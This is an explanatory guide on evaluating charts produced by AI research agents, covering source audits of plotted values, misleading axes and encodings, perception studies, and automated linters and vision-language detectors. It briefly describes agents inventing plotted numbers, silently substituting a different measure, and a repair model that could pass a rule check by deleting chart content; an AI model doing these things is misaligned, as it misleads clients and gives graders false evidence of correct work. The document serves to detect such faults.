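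The lowest scores mainly reflect missing sources or missing charts. Even a chart with nine contradictions scores the equivalent of 10 out of 100, so a system can average 5.75 only if many of its charts have no usable source or some of its reports have no charts. The higher scores are harder to trust, because the method counts contradictions and not missing evidence. If the cited page gives revenue only for the fourth quarter, the agent could invent the other three bars without contradicting that page. The penalty for a real contradiction is also small, since a chart with the stale 118 would still get 9 out of 10. Ma and colleagues report good agreement between their judge and people on the combined visual score, but give no separate figure for this check.

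Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research*, count missing evidence separately. They have a model, GPT-5.4, read every number in a chart and look for it in the evidence attached to the chart. A match must have the same measure, unit, entity and period, and the value must be within 10%. If the attached evidence doesn't settle the matter, the model searches the web. These are the results for five systems on 100 topics, combining both searches:

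| System | Correct | Wrong | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| System by Yue and colleagues | 86.1% | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 63.2% | 15.4% | 21.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.6% | 10.2% | 31.2% |
| System by Ma and colleagues | 37.4% | 17.8% | 44.8% |
| System by Yang and colleagues | 9.7% | 13.5% | 76.8% |

For the system by Ma and colleagues, numbers that the audit couldn't find outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one, so a check that counts only contradictions would miss the larger group. A citation is also weak evidence that the plotted numbers are right. Every chart from OpenAI Deep Research came with a source, and 99% of those sources were accessible and relevant, but over a third of the plotted numbers failed the audit.

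For the system by Yang and colleagues, the general impression was far from the result of the audit. In the original evaluation, a model judged its reports more verifiable than those of a simpler system on 86% of topics. Verifiability meant that readers could check the information using citations and source notes, and none of the five criteria required comparing plotted values with their sources. The two evaluations aren't directly comparable, because Yue and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4.1, while the original test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yue and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 in their own system and the one by Ma and colleagues, so the table is better evidence about methods than about what current models can do.

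Even these audit figures are generous, since a 10% tolerance would accept the draft's 118. That tolerance may be reasonable when a model reads numbers from an image, but not when the grader has the chart's data. The matching rule is worth keeping because it would catch the swapped quarters that *DEEPCHART* misses.

Human reviewers may not notice differences that an audit finds. Three reviewers compared reports on 20 topics, without knowing which system wrote each one, and judged which had the more accurate numbers. They chose the system by Yue and colleagues on 35% of topics and OpenAI Deep Research on 25%, and called the rest a tie. In the audit, the two systems were 23 percentage points apart.

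Checking charts at the end doesn't necessarily fix them. Yue and colleagues tested a system that decides what to plot, looks for data, and then verifies the values. In a sample of 20 reports, verification raised the share of supported values from 11.1% to 19.2%. A stricter filter that kept only fully supported charts cut the average number of charts per report from 6 to 1.45. Their own system instead changes the plan when the data isn't available, for example by choosing another measure or range of years, and drops the chart if it finds nothing suitable.

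That reduces invented numbers but creates a new risk for the client. If the agent can't find quarterly revenue and plots annual revenue instead, every number may be correct and well sourced, but the chart doesn't show what was requested. The grader should compare the finished chart with the original intent and treat a substitution as an error if the agent didn't disclose it, though a disclosed substitution may be the best available answer.

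For each plotted value, the grader should record whether the source supports it, contradicts it or doesn't contain it. A value that isn't in the source may still be right, because the agent may have cited the wrong page or calculated it from figures on several pages. The grader should ask the agent for the source or the calculation. If the agent can't supply either, the value stays unverified.

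## Decide when an axis or visual encoding misleads

The revenue chart can plot the right four numbers from the final accounts and still exaggerate the company's growth if its vertical axis starts at 100. This can happen unintentionally, because Excel's automatic settings often start an axis above zero when the values are close together. The file may then contain no axis minimum for a program to read, so the grader has to look at the rendered chart and decide whether the axis is fair.

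These rules cover most charts in business documents:

| Feature | Rule | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bars, columns and filled areas | Start the value axis at zero | Range bars; bars that show change from a stated baseline |
| Lines and points | Choose a range that shows the changes that matter | Start at zero if readers will compare heights |
| Axis direction | Put larger values higher up or further right | Ranks, depths |
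| Two value axes | Use them only for different units, and show which series belongs to which | None |
| Logarithmic axis | Use it for lines or points, and label it | None for bars |
| Time axis | Space the points by the time between them | None |
| Pies | Show the parts of one whole, drawn flat | None |
| Bars and bubbles | Make the length or area proportional to the value | Range bars, where length shows a difference |

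### Why bars start at zero

Readers compare bars by their length. A bar for 110 should be 7.8% longer than a bar for 102, which requires both to start at zero. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart of a tax rise that breaks this rule. The second bar is six times as tall as the first, but the tax rate it shows is only 1.13 times as high, a rise of 4.6 percentage points.

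A line shows values by position and slope, so its distance from the bottom of the chart doesn't have to mean anything. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, whom Correll and colleagues quote, use the term "proportional ink" for the principle that the shaded part of a chart should be proportional to the number it represents. A line has no shaded part, but an area chart does, so an area chart needs a zero baseline even though its top edge is a line.

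### Measure the distortion

Edward Tufte's *lie factor* divides the change a reader sees by the change in the data. With the axis starting at 100, the first and last revenue columns are 2 and 10 units tall, a visible rise of 400%. The real rise is 7.84%, so the lie factor is about 51.

For bars on a cut axis, the calculation reduces to

lie factor = a / (a − t)

where a is the first value and t is the start of the axis. Here that is 102 / 2, or 51. The last value cancels out, so the lie factor would still be 51 if revenue had risen only to 103.

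Accounting researchers use two related measures for graphs in annual reports. The *graph discrepancy index* (GDI) is the lie factor minus 1, as a percentage:

GDI = (visible change / real change − 1) × 100%

The *relative graph discrepancy* (RGD) compares the height of the last bar, h, with the height it should have given the first bar, h*:

RGD = (h − h*) / h*

On the revenue chart, h is 10 and h* is 2 × 110 / 102, or 2.16. The RGD is therefore 3.6, which means that the last column is 4.6 times as tall as it should be. The GDI is 5,000%. The next table shows how all three measures change with the start of the axis:

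| Axis starts at | Visible rise | Lie factor | GDI | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 20 | 9.8% | 1.2 | 24% | 0.02 |
| 50 | 15.4% | 2.0 | 96% | 0.07 |
| 90 | 66.7% | 8.5 | 750% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 400% | 51 | 5,000% | 3.6 |

Accounting studies have commonly used a GDI of 5% or 10% as the limit for an acceptable graph. The 5% limit is very strict for a chart like this one. Starting the axis at 5 gives a GDI just over 5%, but makes the last column only 0.4% taller than it should be, which nobody would notice. The limit is useful for choosing which charts to check more closely, but it's a poor measure of how much a chart misleads.

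The RGD is better for judging severity because it depends on how different the bars look. If revenue had risen from 102 to 103 on the axis starting at 100, the GDI would still be 5,000%, but the RGD would fall from 3.6 to 0.49. If revenue had not changed, the RGD would be zero and the GDI would be undefined. Both measures compare only the first and last bars, so if the chart's message is about a dip in the third quarter, the grader should apply them to the second and third bars instead.

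### What a cut axis does to readers

In a 2015 experiment on deceptive charts, Pandey and colleagues asked people to rate the difference between values in bar charts. People rated it as larger when the axis didn't start at zero. The experiment used only single pairs of charts, so Correll and colleagues extended it to more designs and had each participant rate many charts.

In the first experiment, 40 participants each rated 48 bar and line charts with axes starting at 0%, 25% or 50%. Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0% raised the perceived size of the change by 0.36 on a five-point scale, and starting it at 50% raised it further. The researchers expected shortened axes to mislead people more in bar charts than in line charts, but found no significant difference.

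The second experiment tested whether a warning built into the chart would reduce the exaggeration. Its 32 participants saw ordinary cut bars, bars with a visible break, and bars that faded out at the bottom. Neither warning reliably reduced the effect. In the third experiment, 25 people typed in the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. Cutting the axis didn't make their estimates of the change less accurate, but they still rated the change as larger when the axis started higher, so reading the values accurately evidently doesn't always prevent the exaggeration.

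*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found the same effect in 83.5% of participants across five studies. People's skill at reading graphs did not predict how strongly it affected them. Doctoral students in quantitative subjects were susceptible too, though slightly less so than those in the humanities when neither group was warned. In the journal version (Yang, 2021), a thorough explanation immediately before the rating task reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

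A footnote such as "axis starts at 100" therefore isn't enough to fix a column chart. Correcting readers afterwards may work better, since research by Winnifred Wijnker found that people misled by a graph don't necessarily stay misled (Leiden University, *Misleading bar and pie charts*, 2022). But a grader can usually have the chart redrawn before the client sees it.

*Misleading graphs in context* (Driessen, Vos and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that a cut axis may not mislead readers of line charts. The researchers showed 247 people a line chart of a fictional bird population that had grown by about 16%. The axis either started at zero or was cut, and the accompanying story described the bird as either endangered or an invasive pest. The story moved opinions of the trend by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, while the axis had no significant effect in the full analysis.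 The researchers concluded that people may be less susceptible to misleading graphs than experts think.

Their data only partly support that conclusion. People who saw the cut axis estimated the growth at 28% to 29% on average, compared with 17% to 22% for those who saw the full axis. The difference was significant until the researchers added graph-reading skill to the model, along with a term that let the effect of the axis vary with skill. In that model, the coefficient for the axis describes only people who scored zero on the skill test. At the average score of about 1.7, the model's estimate of the difference is still about 9 percentage points. The study is good evidence that context can matter more than the axis when people form an opinion, but it doesn't show that cutting the axis of a line chart leaves their estimates unchanged.

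All of these experiments used simple charts with no real decision at stake, so they can't show how often a truncated axis changes a board's decision. They do support a strict rule for bar charts, and they are evidence against assuming that line charts are automatically safe.

### When cutting the axis is right

Starting an axis at zero can also mislead. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart tweeted by *National Review* that plots global temperature on an axis starting at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes the warming trend almost disappear. This is misleading because zero is an arbitrary point on the Fahrenheit scale and a change of a degree or two in global temperature matters a great deal.

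Correll and colleagues argue from cases like this that charts don't divide neatly into honest and dishonest ones. How large a difference should look depends on how much it matters, and whoever chooses the axis has to judge that because the data alone can't determine it. Tableau (2020) describes one position in the debate, which is to set the axis by the range of the data or a standard measure of effect size. In an experiment by Witt that Correll and colleagues review, people made the fewest errors in classifying effects when the axis covered 1.5 standard deviations. That range is useful for comparing groups in a scientific study, but four quarterly totals don't have a meaningful standard deviation of that kind.

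For a business line chart, the grader can compare the visible movement with the changes the client would act on. If a company's profit margin normally moves by no more than half a percentage point, a fall from 31% to 29% should be easy to see. If quarterly revenue often moves by $5 million for seasonal reasons, an axis that makes a $2 million rise look steep exaggerates noise.

Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, worked out which comparisons a cut axis can reverse. Suppose sales in the north rise from 80 to 100 and sales in the south rise from 50 to 60. The north has the larger rise both in dollars and as a percentage. Cutting the axis takes the same amount off every bar, so the north's rise of 20 always looks larger than the south's rise of 10. But the apparent percentages change:

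| Axis starts at | Visible rise, north | Visible rise, south |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 20% |
| 20 | 33% | 33% |
| 40 | 50% | 100% |

If N and S are the two starting values and ΔN and ΔS are the rises, the visible percentages are equal when the axis starts at

t = (ΔS × N − ΔN × S) / (ΔS − ΔN)

In this case t is (10 × 80 − 20 × 50) / (10 − 20), or 20. Starting the axis above 20 makes the south appear to grow faster.

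Long and Kay tested the effect of cutting the axis by showing 122 people grouped bar charts of monthly profits. Cutting the axis had no measurable effect when people had to pick the month with the larger difference. When they had to pick the larger percentage change, a cut that reversed the visible order lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.5 percentage points, while a cut that preserved the order did no measurable harm.

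These participants knew which quantity to judge and had practised with feedback. Someone looking at a slide hasn't had that preparation, and may want to know the difference, the percentage or both. Long and Kay advise against a fixed cut when the designer doesn't know how people will use the chart, as is usual with a deck. Their results are a reason to treat some bar charts with cut axes as minor faults, but not to drop the rule that bars start at zero.

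An agent can usually show small changes without starting a bar chart's axis above zero. For the revenue chart, it could use a line with a labelled axis, or columns showing growth of 0%, 2.0%, 4.9% and 7.8% since the first quarter. Those columns start at zero and make the growth easy to see.

Some common charts need a different baseline:

- **Index charts** set one period to 100 and show the rest relative to it. The revenue figures become 100, 102.0, 104.9 and 107.8. A line can stay close to 100. Bars can also start at 100 if the chart makes clear that their length shows the change since the first quarter.
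- **Process charts** compare measurements with a target. If a machine should put 500 grams in each packet and the limits are 498 and 502, an axis starting at zero would hide every fault. The chart should show the target and limits as lines.
- **Range bars** run from a low value to a high one, such as the lowest and highest share price in a month. The length shows the difference between the two ends, and a cut axis keeps those lengths in proportion as long as it doesn't cut off either end.

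A waterfall chart shows how a total changes step by step. The steps are floating bars, like range bars, but the bars for the opening and closing totals start at the baseline. Starting the axis above zero therefore exaggerates the difference between the totals, even though the steps stay in proportion to each other.

### Direction, spacing and second axes

Cut axes get most of the attention, but other faults can cause more outright misreading. Rho, Rau and colleagues (2024), in *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs*, tested 14 kinds of fault on undergraduates. Each student answered questions about 56 faulty charts and 56 sound ones drawn from the same data, and the analysis covered 68 students. These are some of the results:

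| Fault | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Uneven time intervals, line chart | 15.4 |
| Inverted vertical axis, line chart | 7.1 |
| Two vertical axes, line chart | 6.3 |
| 3D pie chart | 4.2 |
| Logarithmic vertical axis, scatter plot | 2.9 |
| 3D bar chart | 1.8 |
| Cut axis, line chart | 1.5 |
| Cut axis, bar chart | 1.4 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer with the sound chart divided by the odds with the faulty one. If 90% of students read the sound chart correctly, about 37% would read the faulty one correctly at a ratio of 15.4, and about 86% would at a ratio of 1.4.

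The low ratios for cut axes don't contradict the earlier experiments, because Rho and colleagues asked for values that students could work out from the axis labels, while Correll and colleagues asked how large the change seemed. The ranking is rough, since some questions were multiple choice and others asked students to type a number or put slices in order. It's still good evidence that a grader who checks only for a zero baseline will miss serious faults.

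**Uneven time intervals** often look even because an agent has plotted the dates as text labels, which Office spaces equally. Suppose revenue was 80 in 2015, 100 in 2020, 104 in 2021 and 108 in 2022. It grew by an average of 4 a year throughout, but equal spacing makes the line climb steeply and then flatten. Dates that are out of order can also mislead. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 chart from Georgia's public health department that sorted COVID-19 cases in five counties from highest to lowest instead of by date, which gave the false impression that cases were falling.

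Value axes need the same check, especially in drawn charts. If the labels 0, 50, 100, 105 and 110 are evenly spaced, the first two intervals cover 50 units each and the last two cover 5 each. No single scale fits the whole axis, so the agent should redraw it.

**An inverted axis** makes a rise look like a fall. Rho and colleagues reproduce a 2014 Reuters chart in which firearm murders appear to drop after Florida's "stand-your-ground" law, because larger numbers are lower on the page. An inverted axis is reasonable when readers expect it, as they do for depth below the sea surface or for league positions, where first place belongs at the top, but they don't expect it for revenue.

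**Two vertical axes** let an agent make two lines appear to have almost any relationship. If revenue uses the left axis and customer numbers use the right, changing the limits of the right axis moves the point where the lines cross. That crossing has no meaning because dollars and customers can't be equal, so the grader should reject any conclusion based on it. Series in the same unit should normally share an axis. If the units differ, two small charts, one above the other, are usually clearer.

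**A logarithmic axis** spaces equal ratios equally, so going from 10 to 100 takes as much space as going from 100 to 1,000. It's useful for values that span a wide range and for comparing growth rates, since steady percentage growth becomes a straight line. But many readers will take it for an ordinary axis unless it's clearly labelled. It doesn't work for bars because it has no zero, so the bars' relative lengths depend on where the axis starts. If it starts at 1, the bar for 1,000 is three times as long as the bar for 10. If it starts at 0.1, the bar for 1,000 is only twice as long.

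The height and width of a line chart also affect how steep its line looks. No single shape is correct, but charts that readers will compare should have the same size and axis range. If one region's axis runs from 100 to 112 and another's runs from 0 to 200, equal growth will look much steeper on the first, even if the charts are the same size.

### Shapes that don't match their numbers

Drawing a chart in 3D distorts its shapes even when the data is correct. In a pie chart, perspective makes the slices at the front look larger and those at the back look smaller (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026, *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*). The third dimension adds no information in a business chart, so the grader can always ask for a flat version.

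A pie should show all the parts of one total, without overlaps. The four quarters can go in a pie because they add up to annual revenue of 423, though slices of 24%, 25%, 25% and 26% would look nearly identical and hide the growth. Answers to a survey question that allows several choices shouldn't, because they overlap. If 60%, 50% and 40% of customers chose three options, the software will scale the slices to fill the circle and draw them as 40%, 33% and 27%, though the labels may still show the original percentages. A pie can't show negative values, so a chart of profits by division needs bars if any division made a loss.

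Bubbles cause a similar problem when an agent scales them by radius. Doubling the radius makes the area four times as large, so a company with twice the revenue appears to have four times as much. Mahbub and colleagues include this fault in their benchmark. The area should be proportional to the value, so when the value doubles, the radius should be multiplied by the square root of 2.

The grader can check the heights of bars against their printed labels. On an axis starting at zero, height divided by labelled value should be the same for every bar. In the drawn revenue chart from earlier, each $1 million is 40,000 of Office's units tall. If the agent drew the fourth rectangle for 118 but labelled it "110", its height is 4,720,000 units, or 42,909 for each labelled million, which is 7.3% too tall.

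A cut axis also makes these ratios unequal, so to distinguish the two faults, the grader also needs to divide the difference in height by the difference in value for each pair of neighbouring bars. If the cut axis is the only fault, the result is the same for every pair. On the faulty drawn chart, it is 40,000 for the first two pairs and about 146,667 for the last, so the fourth bar doesn't fit the scale. If two neighbouring bars have equal labels, their heights should be equal too.

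It is even quicker to check whether the bars' heights are in the same order as their labels. Changing where an ordinary axis starts never makes the bar for a smaller value taller than the bar for a larger one, so if a bar labelled 107 is taller than one labelled 110, either the labels or the heights are wrong.

### When the instructions specify the axis

Clients sometimes ask for an axis that breaks these rules. A finance team may want its new column chart to match last quarter's, whose axis started at 100, or a rubric may require a valuation chart to start at $15. An agent that follows a clear instruction hasn't made an error, and the grader shouldn't deduct points under a general rule about zero baselines.

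The grader can still check whether the agent warned the client. A note such as "The axis starts at 100 as requested, which makes growth of 7.8% look much larger" gives the client a chance to reconsider. The grader should use separate criteria for following the instruction and disclosing the distortion, so that a compliant chart doesn't lose marks twice.

Without such an instruction, the criterion for the revenue chart could be "The quarterly revenue columns start at zero". For a line chart, it might be "The axis range shows the fall in margin without making normal monthly variation look like a trend". Applying this second criterion requires judgement, so the task should also state how much the margin normally varies.

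## Detect misleading charts automatically

A program can apply many of these axis and encoding rules without a person looking at every chart. A *chart linter* is a program that tests a chart's data and settings against fixed design rules. It relies on *axis metadata*, the tick labels, tick positions, limits and direction of each axis. The alternative is to show a VLM the rendered chart and ask what, if anything, is misleading.

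A linter gives the same result every time and can identify the setting that broke a rule, but it finds only faults that somebody has written a rule for. A VLM needs only the image and could in principle detect any fault, but it also reports faults that aren't there.

### Read the settings of a native chart

A native chart already contains most of its axis metadata. In the older Office format, a linter can apply the main rules by reading these parts of the chart's XML:

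| Rule | Where to look | Report it if |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and areas start at zero | `c:min` and `c:max` on the value axis | The minimum is above 0, or the maximum is below 0 |
| The axis doesn't cut off any data | `c:min` and `c:max` | A plotted value lies outside the limits |
| Larger values are higher or further right | `c:orientation` | A value axis has `maxMin` |
| Bars and areas don't use a log scale | `c:logBase` | It is present |
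| All series share a value axis | `c:axId` in each plot | Two plots use different value axes |
| The chart is flat | `c:view3D`, or a plot such as `c:pie3DChart` | Either is present |
| A pie shows one whole | Cached values and number format | A value is negative, or percentages don't add up to 100 |
| Dates are spaced by time | `c:dateAx` or `c:catAx` | Unevenly spaced dates are on a `c:catAx` |
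| Bubbles scale by area | `c:sizeRepresents` | It is `w`, for width |

An axis runs in the normal direction if `c:orientation` is missing, and its scale is linear if `c:logBase` is missing. The newer chart format keeps its axis limits in `cx:valScaling`, so it needs separate code.

Simple versions of these rules raise false alarms. A scatter chart has two value axes, one horizontal and one vertical, so a linter that only counts value axes will flag every one. Horizontal bar charts often have a reversed category axis to put the first item at the top, which is harmless. The test for a total of 100 should apply only to percentages, not to amounts such as quarterly revenue.

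Hidden axes need checking too. If `c:delete` is 1, the reader sees no numbers on the axis, but an axis minimum of 100 can still cut off the bottom of the columns.

A linter can't determine whether the client asked for an axis that starts at 100, or whether the categories in a pie chart overlap, so it should report what it finds and leave the exceptions to the rubric or a person.

### Check the rendering when the minimum is missing

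If `c:min` is missing, the program that draws the chart sets the axis minimum, which may not be zero. `c:min` is often missing from charts made by code, because libraries such as python-pptx write it only if the code sets a minimum.

Excel users often cite a rule that Excel starts the axis above zero when the smallest value is more than five-sixths of the largest. For the revenue chart, the ratio is 102 / 110, or 0.93, so under that rule Excel would start the axis above zero. If it started at 98, the last column would be three times as tall as the first, even though nobody chose that minimum.

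When an axis has no set minimum, a linter should return "unknown" instead of assuming zero or relying on the threshold. The automatic minimum can vary with the program, the type of chart and its size, so LibreOffice may draw a different axis from the one the client sees in PowerPoint. For an "unknown" result, the grader should check a slide rendered in the client's own program. On a Windows machine with Excel, a script can also read the minimum in use from the axis's `MinimumScale` property and check `MinimumScaleIsAuto` to see whether Excel chose it.

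Automatic axis limits can change after delivery. If revenue had been 85 in the first quarter, the ratio would be 0.77 and the columns would start at zero. If the client later replaced that quarter with a new one, the axis might start near 100 instead. A fixed minimum of zero is safer for columns in a deck that the client will update, provided that no value can become negative.

### How linters and VLMs compare

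*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on two datasets. *Misviz* has 2,604 real charts from the web, 1,791 of them (69%) misleading. Over half of the misleading ones come from a website that collects bad charts, and the sound ones come from a Reddit community that shares good charts. *Misviz-synth* has 57,665 charts, each with at most one fault. A program drew them from real data tables, so their axis metadata is known exactly.

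The datasets cover 12 types of fault, and the linter has rules for six of them:

| Fault | Share of real charts | Share of synthetic charts | Linter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes don't match the printed values | 32.6% | 5.5% | No |
| 3D effects | 14.0% | 2.2% | No |
| Truncated axis | 8.7% | 0.8% | Yes |
| Pie that doesn't show parts of a whole | 6.2% | 1.2% | No |
| Uneven tick intervals | 5.1% | 15.8% | Yes |
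| Two value axes | 3.0% | 3.0% | Yes |
| Groups of unequal width | 2.8% | 2.1% | Yes |
| Continuous values cut into colour bands | 1.9% | 4.0% | No |
| Misused line chart | 1.8% | 2.2% | No |
| Items out of order | 1.5% | 8.4% | Shuffled dates only |
| Inverted axis | 1.2% | 11.9% | Yes |
| Axis range too wide or too narrow | 1.1% | 4.0% | No |

The linter reads a table that lists each tick's axis, label and relative position. The faulty axis from the previous section has evenly spaced ticks labelled 0, 50, 100, 105 and 110. Because the labels don't rise evenly, the chart breaks the rule on tick intervals.

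These are the main results. *Precision* is the share of flagged charts that are misleading, and *recall* is the share of misleading charts that the method flags. The last column gives the share of misleading charts for which the method named exactly the right faults.

| Method | Charts | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Exact faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linter, true metadata | Synthetic | 69.4% | 99.7% | 52.2% | 51.4% |
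| Linter, extracted metadata | Synthetic | 67.9% | 98.7% | 50.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-o3 | Synthetic | 68.2% | 78.4% | 69.2% | 44.3% |
| Linter, extracted metadata | Real | 36.5% | 63.1% | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Real | 84.1% | 84.5% | 94.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-o3 | Real | 83.5% | 86.6% | 90.1% | 58.8% |

With true metadata, the linter was almost never wrong when it flagged a synthetic chart, but it missed nearly half of the misleading ones, mostly because it has no rules for six of the fault types. The six types it does cover account for about 69% of the misleading synthetic charts, so it could have found at most that share. It also missed some faults of those types because Tonglet and colleagues designed the rules to favour precision and wrote some of them narrowly.

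The 99.7% may not carry over to a business deck. As described, the rule on truncated axes applies to every vertical axis that starts above zero, even on line charts, where starting above zero is often the right choice. The rule on tick intervals would also flag a properly labelled logarithmic axis, because steps such as 1, 10, 100 are unequal. A grader who reuses these rules should make exceptions for line charts and properly labelled logarithmic axes.

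To run the linter on real charts, Tonglet and colleagues had to extract the axis metadata from images. They used a version of DePlot, the chart-to-table model, that they had trained only on synthetic charts, and it often failed on real ones. The linter's precision fell to 63.1%. Since 69% of Misviz charts are misleading, a chart picked at random was more likely to be misleading than one the linter had flagged.

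The VLMs did much better on real charts, but accuracy alone makes them look better than they are, because a program that flagged every chart in Misviz would be right 69% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored only 54.0%. Tonglet and colleagues also trained a classifier on images and axis metadata, which reached 72.8% on the real charts, slightly better than flagging everything.

Models found it harder to name a chart's faults than to notice that it was misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-32B flagged 95.9% of the misleading charts but named exactly the right faults in only 4.8% of them. Even GPT-o3 named exactly the right faults in only 58.8%, so an agent acting on its feedback would often try to fix the wrong thing. These are 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better.

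The human labels are also imperfect. For the charts that Tonglet and colleagues labeled themselves, agreement between annotators on the type of fault was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some categories overlap. For example, a time axis that runs backwards could count as inverted or as out of order. Some of the model answers marked wrong may therefore be defensible.

### What the VLM got wrong

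Tonglet and colleagues examined 60 of GPT-4.1's errors, 30 from each dataset:

| Error | Real charts | Synthetic charts |
|---|---|---|
| Applied a definition wrongly | 14 | 13 |
| Misjudged the size of a bar or slice | 10 | 3 |
| Misread the axis | 2 | 14 |
| Failed on a complex chart | 2 | 0 |
| Missed a 3D effect | 2 | 0 |

The mistakes in applying definitions were often simple. GPT-4.1 reported two value axes because a chart had several lines, although all the lines shared one axis. It also rejected pie charts whose labels didn't add up to 100, even though the labels were amounts, not percentages. A program that applies fixed definitions avoids the first mistake, and can avoid the second by checking the number format.

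Size errors matter because a mismatch between sizes and printed values is the most common fault in Misviz. With the height-to-label check from the previous section, a grader doesn't have to rely on a model's reading of the image to find these mismatches.

GPT-4.1's errors on the real charts rarely came from misreading the axis. This suggests that a VLM could supply a linter with axis metadata where the retrained DePlot failed, though Tonglet and colleagues didn't test that combination. Axes with many tick marks would need care, because they accounted for most of the axis errors on synthetic charts.

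Reliability also varies with the type of fault. Tonglet and colleagues separately ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B on unlabelled images from the web and checked ten of its flags for each fault type. The model was right on all ten flags for 3D effects, nine for uneven ticks, two for truncated axes and none for misused line charts. A grader who trusts a model because it spots 3D effects could be badly misled by its other flags.

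Asking the model to mark the fault on the chart isn't a dependable way to check its answer. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B drew boxes around the misleading parts of charts, its boxes overlapped the correct ones by only 13.1% on average (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover).

### Most flags on a good deck can be false

Precision depends on the share of charts that are misleading, so GPT-o3's 86.6% precision applies only to a collection like Misviz. To estimate the model's precision on an agent's charts, the grader first needs the model's *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound charts it flags as misleading.

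Out of 1,000 Misviz charts, about 690 are misleading and 310 are sound. GPT-o3 flags 90.1% of the misleading ones, or 622. These make up 86.6% of all its flags, so it flags 718 charts, 96 of them sound. Its false-alarm rate is 96 / 310, or 31%.

Now suppose that 10% of an agent's charts are misleading. Out of 1,000 charts, the model flags 90 of the 100 misleading ones and 279 of the 900 sound ones. Only 90 of its 369 flags are right, or about one in four. The general formula is

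share of flags that are right = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of charts that are misleading. With GPT-o3's figures, it gives these results:

| Misleading charts | Flags per 1,000 charts | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 718 | 87% |
| 30% | 487 | 55% |
| 10% | 369 | 24% |
| 5% | 340 | 13% |

So as the agent gets better at making charts, each flag is less likely to be correct. Feeding these flags directly into a reward would penalize the agent for sound charts far more often than for misleading ones. If 10% of charts are misleading, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 3% for three out of four flags to be correct.

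The linter wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the sound synthetic charts. If its rules suit the charts here as well as they suited the synthetic ones, it would flag about 52 of the 100 misleading charts and three of the 900 sound ones, so about 95% of its flags would be right.

Both estimates are rough. The charts in Misviz that aren't misleading are often elaborate, and a model might raise fewer false alarms on plain column charts. An agent's charts may also have a different mix of faults from the human-made charts on those websites. A grader can replace the 31% with a better figure by running the model on a few hundred ordinary charts that people have already checked.

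### Give a model the chart's code

A native chart's XML is text, so a language model could read it instead of an image of the chart. Two 2026 studies tested something similar with Vega-Lite, a format that describes a chart in structured text.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?* (Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list of 57 design rules and the text of 2,000 synthetic charts, and asked which rules each chart broke. The correct answers came from Draco, an existing system that checks charts against design rules written as logical constraints. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 0.68 from the text alone and 0.72 when it also saw the image. On 307 real charts from GitHub, it scored 0.74 and 0.78, but those charts broke only 16 of the 57 rules.

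A program can check all 57 rules exactly, so a grader has little reason to use a model for them. A model is more useful for judgements that nobody can state as precise rules, such as whether a line chart's range makes normal variation look like a trend, but these studies don't test such judgements.

The second study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Rules?* (Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), reports results by rule for five open models. The strongest, GPT-OSS 20B, scored 0.99 on the rule against logarithmic scales for bars and areas, a rule that depends on one setting in the text. It scored 0.04 on a rule about overlapping bars, perhaps because the model has to work out where the bars would fall. Overlap is easier to see in the rendered chart.

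Rewriting Draco's rules in plain English instead of formal notation raised the score of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 0.058 to 0.145. That score is still far too low to be useful, but the improvement is a good reason to write the rules in a grading prompt as ordinary sentences.

Models were better at fixing faults than at finding them, but the repair prompt told them which rule the chart had broken. In the principles study, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed the named fault from 94.3% of charts, and the total number of violations fell by about 28%. The researchers didn't check whether the repaired charts still showed the same data. A model could pass the test by deleting the part that broke the rule, so a grader should repeat the data checks on any chart an agent has repaired.

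Bonás and colleagues built a pipeline for charts stored as images. ChartCoder writes plotting code from the image, GPT-OSS 20B reads the code and lists design problems, and the user chooses which ones to fix. On 1,000 charts, the system made 10,452 recommendations, or about ten per chart. They fell into ten groups, covering axis formatting, legends and colours that colour-blind readers can't tell apart, among others.

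The researchers didn't test whether the recommendations were correct. The prompt asked for all visual design problems and didn't separate misleading choices from matters of taste, so the ten suggestions per chart aren't necessarily ten faults. Some could be about errors in the recovered code. If ChartCoder gets an axis limit wrong, for example, GPT-OSS may criticize a limit that isn't in the original chart. Such a system may help somebody improve a chart, but a grader shouldn't deduct marks for its suggestions without checking them against the image.

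### Being fooled is different from missing a fault

Several benchmarks test whether a misleading chart leads a model to the wrong answer, which is different from testing whether the model would flag the chart. A model can answer correctly by reading the printed numbers without mentioning the truncated axis, or it can detect the fault and still give the wrong answer.

Misleading ChartQA, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, is a test of the first kind. It has 3,026 multiple-choice questions about charts with 21 types of fault. Each question includes a wrong answer that looks right to a reader who takes the chart at face value. On a sample of 605 questions, the best of 16 models answered 48.0% correctly, and GPT-4o answered 34.9%. Guessing would score about 25%, and people averaged 39% in an earlier study of similar questions.

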